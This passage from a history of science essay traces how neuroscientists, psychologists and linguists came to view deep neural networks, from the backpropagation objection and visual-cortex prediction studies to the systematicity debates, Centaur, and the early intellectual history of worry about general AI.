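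The difficulty lies in the backward step, in which the algorithm sends the error signal back through the layers and multiplies it at each connection by that connection's weight. Nerve cells send pulses in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, each as strong as its forward counterpart, and nobody knew what could keep the two sets matched. The algorithm also needs correct answers to compare its output with, but babies do not receive large sets of labelled examples.

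In an interview, Crick called parallel distributed processing, the neural network research of the 1980s, "more brain-like" than ordinary computing. He thought its ideas would probably become more useful, though he added that one couldn't be sure. *Neural Networks*, a National Academies Press account of a scientific symposium from around 1990, describes neuroscientists who had first resisted such models but were gradually accepting them, provided that modellers respected biology. One speaker, James Bower, said that the only way to understand the brain was "to let the structure itself tell us what is going on". On that view, neuroscientists could learn very little from a network that an engineer had built to read postcodes.

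Interest then fell again. In *Hopfield and Hinton's neural network revolution and the future of AI*, the cognitive scientist Brad Wyble, who entered college in the early 1990s, recalls that trained networks were at a low point, so Wyble tuned models by hand to match known biology. Wyble's interest in learning networks returned with Thomas Serre's models of the monkey visual system, which could classify natural photographs years before AlexNet. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that some brain researchers had started to change their minds before the 2012 ImageNet contest.

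### Predicting neurons in the visual cortex

The brain recognises objects by passing signals through a chain of areas called the ventral stream. Cells in the first area, V1, respond to edges at particular angles. Cells further along, in V4 and then in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), respond to more complex shapes and, in some cases, to whole objects such as faces. Neuroscientists had good models of V1 but little success predicting how a cell in V4 or IT would respond to a new picture.

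In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) built a network to recognise objects and only afterwards checked whether it resembled the brain. For the brain data, they placed electrodes at 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques, and showed the animals 5,760 pictures for a tenth of a second each. Each picture showed a computer-generated object, such as a car or a face, on an unrelated background, and the objects varied in size, angle and position. The team counted the electrical pulses at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

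Next they ran the same pictures through the network and noted the output f_k(x) of each unit *k* for each picture *x*. For every recording site they looked for the weighted sum of unit outputs that came closest to the recorded response:

predicted response(x) = Σₖ wₖ f_k(x)

This is ordinary linear regression, which changes the weights w_k but not the network. The top layer had 1,250 outputs. With so many weights to adjust, a good fit on the pictures used for fitting would prove little, so the team tested the predictions on other pictures.

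Finally they corrected for noise, because a neuron does not respond in exactly the same way each time the same picture appears, and no model can predict the random part. In essence, the score is

explained share = r² / ρ

where *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the new pictures, and ρ is the share of the site's variation that repeats from one showing to the next. If 60% of a site's variation repeats and a model accounts for 30% of the total, the model has explained half of what anyone could explain. Researchers call this kind of score neural predictivity.

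The network's top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median site in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below it explained 51.7% in V4, where the best competing model explained 34.1%. Recordings from the monkeys were used only in the final regression, not to build the network.

Yamins and colleagues also compared thousands of smaller networks and found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it tended to predict IT. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks that the team had optimised for recognition. The networks that were best at recognition predicted IT as well as networks that the team had selected for predicting IT. This supported the explanation that evolution and experience shaped the visual cortex for recognising objects, so anything else shaped for the same job will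 resemble it. The team's main network also predicted IT much better than a hypothetical model given every picture's category, which was evidence against the idea that IT cells simply signal categories and that any good classifier would therefore predict them.

However, about half of the explainable variance remained unexplained, and the result had no bearing on Crick's objection. Yamins and colleagues drew the network's internal weights at random within bounds, rather than setting them by backpropagation, and searched for the bounds and layouts that worked best. They found that the finished network's computations resembled the brain's, which could be true even if brains and machines learn in completely different ways.

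A second group reached a similar conclusion in the same year by another method. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 sets of model features with recordings from monkeys and brain scans of people. For each of the 4,186 possible pairs of 92 pictures, the researchers measured how differently the brain responded to the two pictures. They did the same for each model and checked whether the two lists of differences agreed, without fitting weights to single neurons. AlexNet agreed best with the brain. Unlike IT, models that had learned without category labels did not separate living from non-living things or group human faces with animal faces. But even AlexNet fell short until the researchers recombined its features to emphasise those divisions.

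These results, together with the success of deep learning in engineering, changed how perception researchers talked. In *Perception Science in the Age of Deep Neural Networks*, VanRullen (2017) wrote that for decades people had thought perception "virtually impossible to match in artificial systems", and asked whether the new models were a threat to the field, an opportunity or a bit of both. In *How Artificial Neural Networks Help Us Understand Neural Networks*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), the researcher Tyler Bonnen says these networks predicted the responses of visual neurons better than any model neuroscientists had built for that purpose.

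### Could the brain use backpropagation after all?

Some neuroscientists then proposed reorganising their subject around ideas from machine learning. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggested that the brain, like a deep network, adjusts itself to reduce cost functions, which measure how badly it is doing at a task. They also suggested that cost functions differ between brain areas and change as a child develops, and that learning happens within specialised structures.

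Their second suggestion addresses the point about labelled photographs, because the brain could produce its own teaching signals. A brain area that later recognises faces might first learn from a crude built-in detector for two dots above a line, then use signals from other areas to learn to tell expressions apart.

Marblestone and colleagues argued that the brain must have some efficient way of working out which connections to change. The simplest alternative to backpropagation is to alter one connection slightly, see whether performance improves, and keep or reverse the change. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, by the estimate given at the symposium around 1990, so trying each of them once, at one trial per second, would take three million years. Altering many at once is quicker but makes it hard to tell which change helped. Backpropagation works out which way to adjust every connection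 in one backward pass. Marblestone and colleagues doubted that purely local rules, such as strengthening a connection when the cells at both ends are active together, could account for how well brains learn.

They listed several circuits of realistic cells that could approximate backpropagation. Other theorists have since developed the idea that feedback connections slightly change the activity of cells in earlier layers. Each cell could then use the difference between its activity with and without the feedback as its error signal, so the brain would need no separate channel for errors. Such proposals weaken the claim that backpropagation is impossible in a brain, but they are far from proof that brains learn this way.

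In 2017 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, argued with three colleagues that AI researchers had gained a great deal from neuroscience and should borrow more. In 2019 Blake Richards and a large group of co-authors proposed that neuroscientists describe brain circuits the way engineers describe artificial neural networks, by their goals, learning rules and architectures. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted brain recordings from people reading or listening to text. The strongest models predicted nearly all of the explainable variance in responses to sentences, though this was much smaller than the total variance because such recordings are very noisy. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better.

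By 2023 the approach had a name, neuroconnectionism. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) argued that critics should judge it as a research programme, by whether it keeps producing new insights rather than by the failures of particular networks. This standard is reasonable for a young field, but it makes the programme hard to refute. Kriegeskorte, Kording and Richards all co-wrote the paper. Because the manifestos had overlapping authors, they are good evidence that a confident new school had formed but weaker evidence of what neuroscientists in general thought.

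### The case against the networks as models of vision

The most thorough criticism came from a group led by Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argued that a model's good predictions do not show that it shares a mechanism with human vision. It borrowed the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands but works in an entirely different way.

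They backed this up with experiments on shortcuts. Researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, in positions that depended on the object's category. Networks learned to classify the pictures by the patches, which is nothing like what a monkey does. Yet when the distances between patches mirrored the distances between categories in the monkeys' data, the pattern of differences between pictures in such a network matched macaque IT as closely as the pattern in a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The experiment shows that a high score can come from the wrong mechanism, but it leaves open whether ordinary networks get their scores that way.

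Other findings cast more doubt on how closely ordinary networks resemble the brain. People shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin call it a cat, whereas networks trained on ImageNet often classify it by its texture. Bowers and colleagues also cite work in which untrained networks, which cannot recognise anything, still predicted brain activity fairly well. The data were also limited. The IT scores in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their likeness to the brain, came from five studies with three monkeys in total. One network ranked in the top ten on one set of V1 recordings and outside the top 110 on another. When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam scanned people looking at a new set of pictures, they found much weaker matches between networks and brain activity than earlier studies had.

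The journal published 29 commentaries on the article, and few commentators defended the networks as they stood. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agreed with part of the criticism but pointed out that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's successes". For example, Bowers and colleagues report that in 2020 networks and people got the same pictures wrong barely more often than expected by chance. A year later, a model trained on 400 million images agreed with people more, though still much less than people agreed with each other.

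Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, saw the opposite trend, in which networks' strategies became less like humans' as the networks grew larger and more accurate. Serre's models were the ones that had won Wyble over. Both trends could be real, since a network can make more human-like mistakes on one test while relying on less human-like features. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, wanted to keep deep learning but study it on problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding a scene or preparing to act. Slagter (2023) sided with the critics and warned that the field "risks another winter" if it ignored them.

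In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues accepted that deep networks would play an important role in modelling human vision, though they still objected to how researchers score the networks and to what they called marketing hype. Even the leading critics now saw a role for the networks, which suggests how far opinion had moved since 1989.

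Researchers have also begun to run the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues asked for, in which the experimenter changes one property of an image and observes the effect. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports one in which people and networks responded in the same way to changes in an image's energy, roughly the strength of its signal and noise. The study also suggests that this similarity may come from the images rather than from any internal similarity between people and networks.

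### Networks trained on the brain itself

The 2014 result impressed people because the network had learned nothing from neurons, but more recent models are trained directly on neural recordings. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while they watched videos. The researchers trained the core of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, froze it, then fitted only the outer parts to each new mouse.

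With the shared core, the model needed less than 30 minutes of recording from a new mouse to reach a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual responses, while a network trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The model also predicted responses to moving dots and striped patches, although it had been trained only on natural video. The team could use the weights linking each neuron to the core to guess which of 11 anatomical types the neuron belonged to, with 32% accuracy compared with 9% by chance. So far the model covers only parts of the visual system, in mice that passively watch a screen.

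Wang and colleagues write that models trained on neural data are "surpassing task-driven approaches" such as the 2014 network. This is progress in prediction, but a network that copies the recordings well does not explain why the cortex works as it does, whereas Yamins and colleagues had offered an explanation. Such a network can even undermine an explanation. Networks trained on recognition have layers that line up with the successive areas of the visual cortex, and many researchers took this as a sign that vision has to work in such stages. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on human brain scans and found no such hierarchy. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* describes small two-layer networks that model V1, the first of these areas,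 in mice and monkeys, which suggests that depth may not matter much there either.

The mouse model is still very useful as a research tool. An experimenter can show it a million pictures overnight, pick out the few that should activate a neuron most strongly, and test only those on a live animal.

### Tools, models and general intelligence

Neuroscientists agree most about AI's usefulness as a tool. They can use a neural network to sort brain scans without thinking that it resembles a brain. When The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, asked neuroscientists which tools of the past five years had been the most transformative, AI and deep learning featured prominently, ahead of genetic methods and advanced brain imaging.

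No survey appears to have asked neuroscientists whether deep networks are good models of the brain or a route to general AI. The evidence consists of papers and public statements, mostly by people who build such models, and even they disagree. In *Neuroscience to AI and back again*, a panel discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the moderator asked for a yes or no on whether some deep networks are the best current models of how primates process what they sense. The panelists gave different answers, although all of them did computational work. In *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence*, speakers at a National Academies workshop, including James DiCarlo, a co-author of the 2014 study, made the milder claim that the most powerful AI tools use algorithms that "both resemble and differ from the human brain".

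Neuroscientists who have written about general AI have mostly stressed what current systems lack. In 2023 Anthony Zador and many co-authors, including DiCarlo, Marblestone and Kording, argued that AI could not yet move and act in the physical world as skilfully as ordinary animals. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to match a living one. They were restating Moravec's paradox, after years of arguing that deep networks resemble the brain.

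Outside neuroscience, a post on the forum LessWrong, *brains and backprop a key timeline crux*, draws a more direct connection by treating whether the brain uses backpropagation as important for forecasting when general AI will arrive. If the brain does, the argument goes, engineers may already have its most important mechanism. Geoffrey Hinton came to suspect that backpropagation might even be better than whatever the brain does. But the learning rule is only one of the three things that Marblestone and colleagues thought the brain relies on. Engineers might still lack the other two, a changing set of goals and inherited structure, and knowing that the brain uses backpropagation would not tell them how to build either.

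## How did psychologists' and linguists' views of AI change?

Psychologists and linguists had argued about neural networks since the 1980s, mainly as models of the mind rather than of brain cells. Most thought that people speak and reason by applying rules to symbols, much as a symbolic AI program does. Connectionists held the opposing view, that neural networks are the best model of the mind. Deep learning reopened the argument after 2012, and networks went on to do several things that the critics had said they could not.

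### Rules and the past tense

The English past tense became the test case. Young children often say "went" and "came" correctly, then say "goed" and "comed" for a while before they recover. Nobody teaches them "goed", so linguists took the mistake as evidence that the child had discovered the rule "add -ed" and was using it too widely. In 1986 David Rumelhart, one of the inventors of backpropagation, and James McClelland produced the same pattern with a network that had no such rule. It converted the sounds of a verb into those of its past tense through a single layer of adjustable weights. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network started adding "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, then recovered with further training.

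Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized the past-tense model in detail in 1988, in a paper of more than a hundred pages. They objected that its errors began just when the researchers suddenly gave the network many regular verbs, and that children's vocabularies do not change so abruptly. They also noted that a network supplied only with sounds cannot distinguish "ring" (past tense "rang") from "wring" ("wrung"). Some of the model's answers were also bizarre. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, cites "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as that of "tour", and adds that children rarely if ever make such mistakes. Pinker and Prince argued that people use a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory for irregular ones.

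Thirty years later, Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell gave the task to a modern network, which learned the past tense of nearly all the verbs and made few bizarre errors. But Maria Corkery and colleagues trained the same design several times from different random starting weights and tested each trained network on made-up verbs. Some agreed with people's answers considerably more than others. It is still an open question whether children learn the past tense the way these networks do.

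### The systematicity argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made a more general attack in 1988. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This can't be a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
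3. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different positions, and that mental processes respond to those positions.
4. The representations in a connectionist network do not have parts arranged in this way.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network, at least at the level where it represents the world.

They compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. The argument also avoided a weakness in an older one, which relied on people's ability to understand infinitely many sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had doubted that ability, pointing to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow. The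 newer argument relied only on people's ability to swap John and the girl in a sentence, which doesn't require infinite abilities.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain might still be a network at a lower level, just as a computer running a symbolic program is made of transistors. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists: they have no adequate theory of the mind if their networks can't explain systematicity, and no alternative to the symbolic theory if the networks explain it by implementing a symbol system.

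The third step is the weakest. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it partly by remarking that no other explanations seemed to be "on offer", which did not rule out later ones. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, a reply in the journal *Minds and Machines*, calls the step an invalid inference to the best explanation. Other critics questioned whether people are as systematic as the first step requires. For decades, though, both sides relied mostly on thought experiments, and networks were too weak for a proper test.

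### What deep learning was missing

The first detailed response to deep learning from cognitive scientists was friendlier than the attacks of 1988. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) said they wanted to build on the successes of deep networks. But they thought these networks mainly recognised patterns, rather than building models of the world that can explain events and support plans. In their account, people start with an infant's grasp of physics (objects are solid and persist over time) and psychology (other people have goals), then learn quickly by working out causes, recombining familiar parts and reusing what they learned from earlier tasks.

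Their best illustration was *Frostbite*, one of the 49 Atari games that DeepMind's system learned to play. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After 924 hours of play, the system scored less than 10% of what a professional tester scored after about two hours of practice. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but after two hours the 83% version still played almost at random. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes. A person could also switch to a new goal at once, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little, while the network would need retraining.

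A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the human player had years of experience and the network started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and a machine meant to learn like a person shouldn't either. They left open whether engineers should build in the prior knowledge or let machines learn it.

Their second challenge was handwriting. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued in 1985 that recognising letters in all the ways people do contains most of the hard problems of AI. Networks could read digits almost as well as people, but the standard training set had 6,000 pictures of each digit. A person can learn an unfamiliar character from one example, then draw it, split it into strokes and invent others in the same style.

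Later systems met some of these demands. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of each game and plans with it, passed typical human performance across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, though it still scored far below the human level on *Frostbite*. Lake and two co-authors reported in 2019 that networks had improved at classifying new characters from one example, but less at drawing and parsing them. The biggest change came from large language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. They acquired a great deal of prior knowledge from their training text, and a user could give them a new goal in a sentence.

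Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had been Pinker's student, was gloomier. In a 2018 appraisal, he listed ten limits of deep learning. He argued that it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and could not distinguish causes from correlations. He also found it opaque and easily fooled by small changes to its input. In one experiment he cited, adding a misleading sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen reading systems from 75% to 36%.

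Marcus thought most of these problems arose because neural networks learn only how to fill gaps between their training examples. He had demonstrated this in 1997 by training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, and then testing them on odd ones. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, a network answered 14, or 1110. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the network had never been trained to switch on its last output unit. It had not learned the rule f(x) = x, which a person would guess from the same examples. Marcus thought the far larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness.

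Marcus gave examples that could be tested. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately say whether they have one, but deep learning had no mechanism for learning a word from a definition. As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to use it on questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Two years later, OpenAI reported that its language model GPT-3 could usually write a sensible sentence with an invented word after reading its definition, and language models now answer the polyester question easily. Marcus also suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall and that disappointed hopes could bring another AI winter, but neither happened. His criticisms that deep learning is opaque and can be fooled have held up better, since researchers still cannot fully explain what a large network is doing and users still find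 inputs that trick it.

### Putting known words together

Brenden Lake, who co-wrote the *Frostbite* paper, and the linguist Marco Baroni tested the systematicity argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They invented a small command language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network had to translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump, and "walk twice" becomes two walks. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs.

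The best network got 99.8% right when trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest. In another test, the training set included "jump" only as a single-word command, alongside commands such as "run twice" and "walk around left". The networks were then tested on combinations such as "jump twice", and the best design got 1.2% right. Training it on 32 different combinations with "jump" raised this to 88.4%, so the networks could learn the pattern but needed many examples. They also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

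The result seemed to vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, but not completely. The best network scored 90.3% when "turn left" replaced "jump", because left turns also occur in the answers to other commands such as "walk left". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that a system can do well on SCAN without generalising strongly, so even a high score would not have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Six years later, the same two researchers reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) that a network had met the challenge. They used a transformer, the ordinary design behind language models, but changed the training. The network practised on 100,000 tiny languages rather than one, each with a randomly generated grammar. For each language, it received some worked examples and had to answer new questions. The researchers then froze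 the network's weights and gave it a language it had not seen.

They also tested 25 people on that language. "Dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat three times", so that "dax fep" means three red circles. After 14 examples, people answered 80.7% of the new questions correctly, and the network answered 82.4% correctly. A network given a simpler version of the same training also solved the "jump" test.

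| SCAN test | Best network, 2017 | Network with the new training, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of commands | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% | 0% |

The similarity between the human and machine scores is less significant than it seems, because Lake and Baroni deliberately put typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them. When the best network picked its most probable answer every time, it got everything right. The improvement on "jump" is more important, because it refutes the claim that an ordinary network cannot be systematic. The last row shows that, as with Marcus's odd numbers, the network still failed when the test went beyond the kinds of problem it had practised.

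However, good scores did not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a theory that explains why minds *have* to be systematic. The transformer's systematicity came from practice rather than its design, since the same transformer failed 99% of the "jump" commands after ordinary training. Lake and Baroni think this may also be true of people, who get better at learning words as they grow up and need years of schooling to master algebra. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that, like people, networks trained on many tasks learned new combinations better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed up.

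In the 2023 study, GPT-4 did worse on the made-up language than people or the specially trained network, according to Devitt of New York University. By then most of the argument had moved to models like GPT-4.

### Chomsky and Piantadosi

Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children hear too little speech to learn grammar from it alone, and must be born with a capacity that restricts which languages they can acquire. In March 2023 he, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published an essay in the *New York Times* that called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They objected that a mind looks for explanations and needs little data to find them, whereas programs like ChatGPT absorb enormous amounts of text and can only describe and predict. They argued that such a program could learn that apples fall without any idea why they must.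 It could also learn languages that no human could, so in their view it could not help explain why human languages are as they are.

The same month, Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, released a paper titled "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". He pointed out that the models produce fluent, grammatical text although nobody gave them a grammar, and that they can do so even when the meaning offers no help. ChatGPT readily wrote sentences like Chomsky's famous example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Open Education Alberta's *Can Large Language Models Inform Cognitive Science?* quotes Piantadosi's judgement that the models use language "in a way that is *remarkably* human".

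The essay in the *Times* had suggested that a program would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone, but current models get it right. It is now hard to argue that text contains too little information for a learner to pick up English syntax without a built-in grammar. But Chomsky's argument was about children. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion word pieces, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, some 3,000 times fewer. The models' success therefore leaves open how children learn grammar from so much less language.

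Chomsky's claim about impossible languages led to experiments. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on English and on versions of English with unnatural rules, such as shuffled word order. The models learned real English more easily, which counted against the claim. The following year Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more kinds of distortion, and found that in most cases the model learned the impossible version just as easily. It seems that further experiments could resolve this disagreement, at least.

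Some disputes about language models probably can't be resolved by testing. *Language models and psychological sciences* (2023) described the models' potential to explain an unprecedented range of mental processes. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff complained that people who dismiss the models as "just" predictors of text rarely say which ability is missing. Critics can reply that a sufficiently flexible system fits anything. Ptolemy's astronomers could match any planet's path by adding enough circles, but this didn't explain why planets move. Millière (2026) traces such disputes to old philosophical disagreements about what language and cognition are.

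There seems to be no poll of psychologists or linguists on the subject, so it is difficult to say how many hold each view. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) invited four groups of scientists to write their opinions on how language models should affect the practice of science, which shows a range of views but not how common each is. The closest thing to a poll is a 2022 survey of researchers who build language software, who split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

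### Hofstadter's reversal

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind publicly. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) he had predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. The result disturbed him, and so did a program that composed passable imitations of Chopin. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes him telling a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified. He feared that the things he most valued in human minds would turn out to be easy to mechanise, not that machines would attack people.

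In January 2018 Hofstadter published an article in *The Atlantic* on the shallowness of Google Translate, which had recently switched to deep learning. He tested it on a short passage about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the distinction between his and hers. A human translator understands that the passage is about a man and a woman and finds another way to say so. Hofstadter also tried German and Chinese, and concluded that the program processed text without understanding any of it. He accepted that a machine might understand language one day, but thought that was extremely far away. The thought of machines replacing human translators frightened and revolted him.

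Hofstadter was still dismissive in June 2022, when he described in *The Economist* how he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. He called it "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, it had no idea that it had no idea.

A year later, in a podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said it was traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had assumed that machines with human-level intelligence were too far off to worry about. Now he thought they might soon eclipse people and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He spoke of "a certain kind of terror of an oncoming tsunami" and said he thought about it every day. He had also long argued that thought depends on loops, in which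 a system perceives and acts on itself. He had not expected networks that pass signals in one direction to do so much, and he saw that their success challenged his theory.

When Douglas Hofstadter explained what had changed his mind, he listed narrow systems as well as chatbots: programs that played chess, then Go, then programs that translated, then ones that answered hard questions and wrote verse. He had expected each of these tasks to require a mind. That gave him good reason to distrust his own forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that machines are about to surpass people in general, since someone who was wrong about what chess requires may also be wrong about what conversation requires. He still didn't admire everything the models produced. In July 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had composed in his voice on why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought it was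 dreadful, and was baffled that intelligent friends wanted to hand their writing over to such systems.

### Centaur

In 2025 a large group of psychologists and AI researchers moved from asking whether language models think like people to training one to predict what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including every choice each participant made. The collection, Psych-101, covers about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. Many of the experiments involve gambling or learning, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The team built their model, Centaur, by adding a small set of weights to Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, and training the added weights on these choices for five days.

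They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. For each choice, Centaur gave a probability *p* to the option that the person went on to pick, and the score was

−(1/N) Σ log p

averaged over all N choices, so that lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. In more familiar terms, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the specialised models gave it 57%. It beat them in all but one experiment. It also did better than Llama on experiments missing from its training data, including a set of logic problems, although Psych-101 contained no studies of logical reasoning.

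Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and other psychologists immediately objected. O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (*Science*, 2025) describes tests by Jeffrey Bowers, the critic of neural networks as models of vision. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and could be made to produce reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers called the model "absurd". These tests fall outside Centaur's training, but a theory of the human mind ought to include the limits of human memory.

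A model can also predict people's choices well without making choices the way they do. Musslick (2025) gives the example of a game in which the better option changes without warning. A model that always expects the player to repeat the last choice will be right on nearly every turn, because people mostly do, but it will never switch options when it plays the game itself. Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one, so part of its score could come from similar shortcuts. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* makes a similar argument. Binz and colleagues had anticipated the problem and let Centaur play three games using only its own earlier choices. In one of them, it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people, and explored the options in a similar way. This check was limited, however, because it covered only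 three games out of 160 experiments.

The more basic complaint would apply even if Centaur predicted behaviour perfectly. *Centaur: A model without a theory* says that successful prediction "does not imply successful explanation", and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, as Bowers had about vision, that a match between Centaur's output and people's does not show a shared mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn took the same position in 1988. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they write that the next step is to turn the model into a theory.

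In one test, researchers used Centaur, a language model that predicts human choices, to improve a theory of how people choose between two products after seeing four expert ratings of each. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the data and suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted the data better than the original study's theories but worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, and found that in all of them people had preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. The new formula was short enough to read and predicted the choices as well as Centaur did.

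## How did worry about general AI enter computer science before language models?

Worry about general AI is much older than deep learning, but for decades it came mainly from mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers, and most computer scientists avoided it. Between about 2009 and 2016, leading researchers began to think it was worth studying loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Many of them still thought it unlikely or a long way off.

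### An idea on the fringe

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

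The argument shows that the machine could improve on its own design, but not by how much. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then never exceeds 20 points, however many times the machine redesigns itself. If each redesign instead adds 50% more than the one before, the tenth alone adds about 384 points. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on superintelligent AI, wrote a long paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, about how large such gains might be, which he called an open problem.

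Most people heard more colourful versions of the idea. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a "Singularity" after which the human era would end, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil promised that ultrasmart machines would bring longer lives and great wealth. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. None of the three was doing mainstream AI research.

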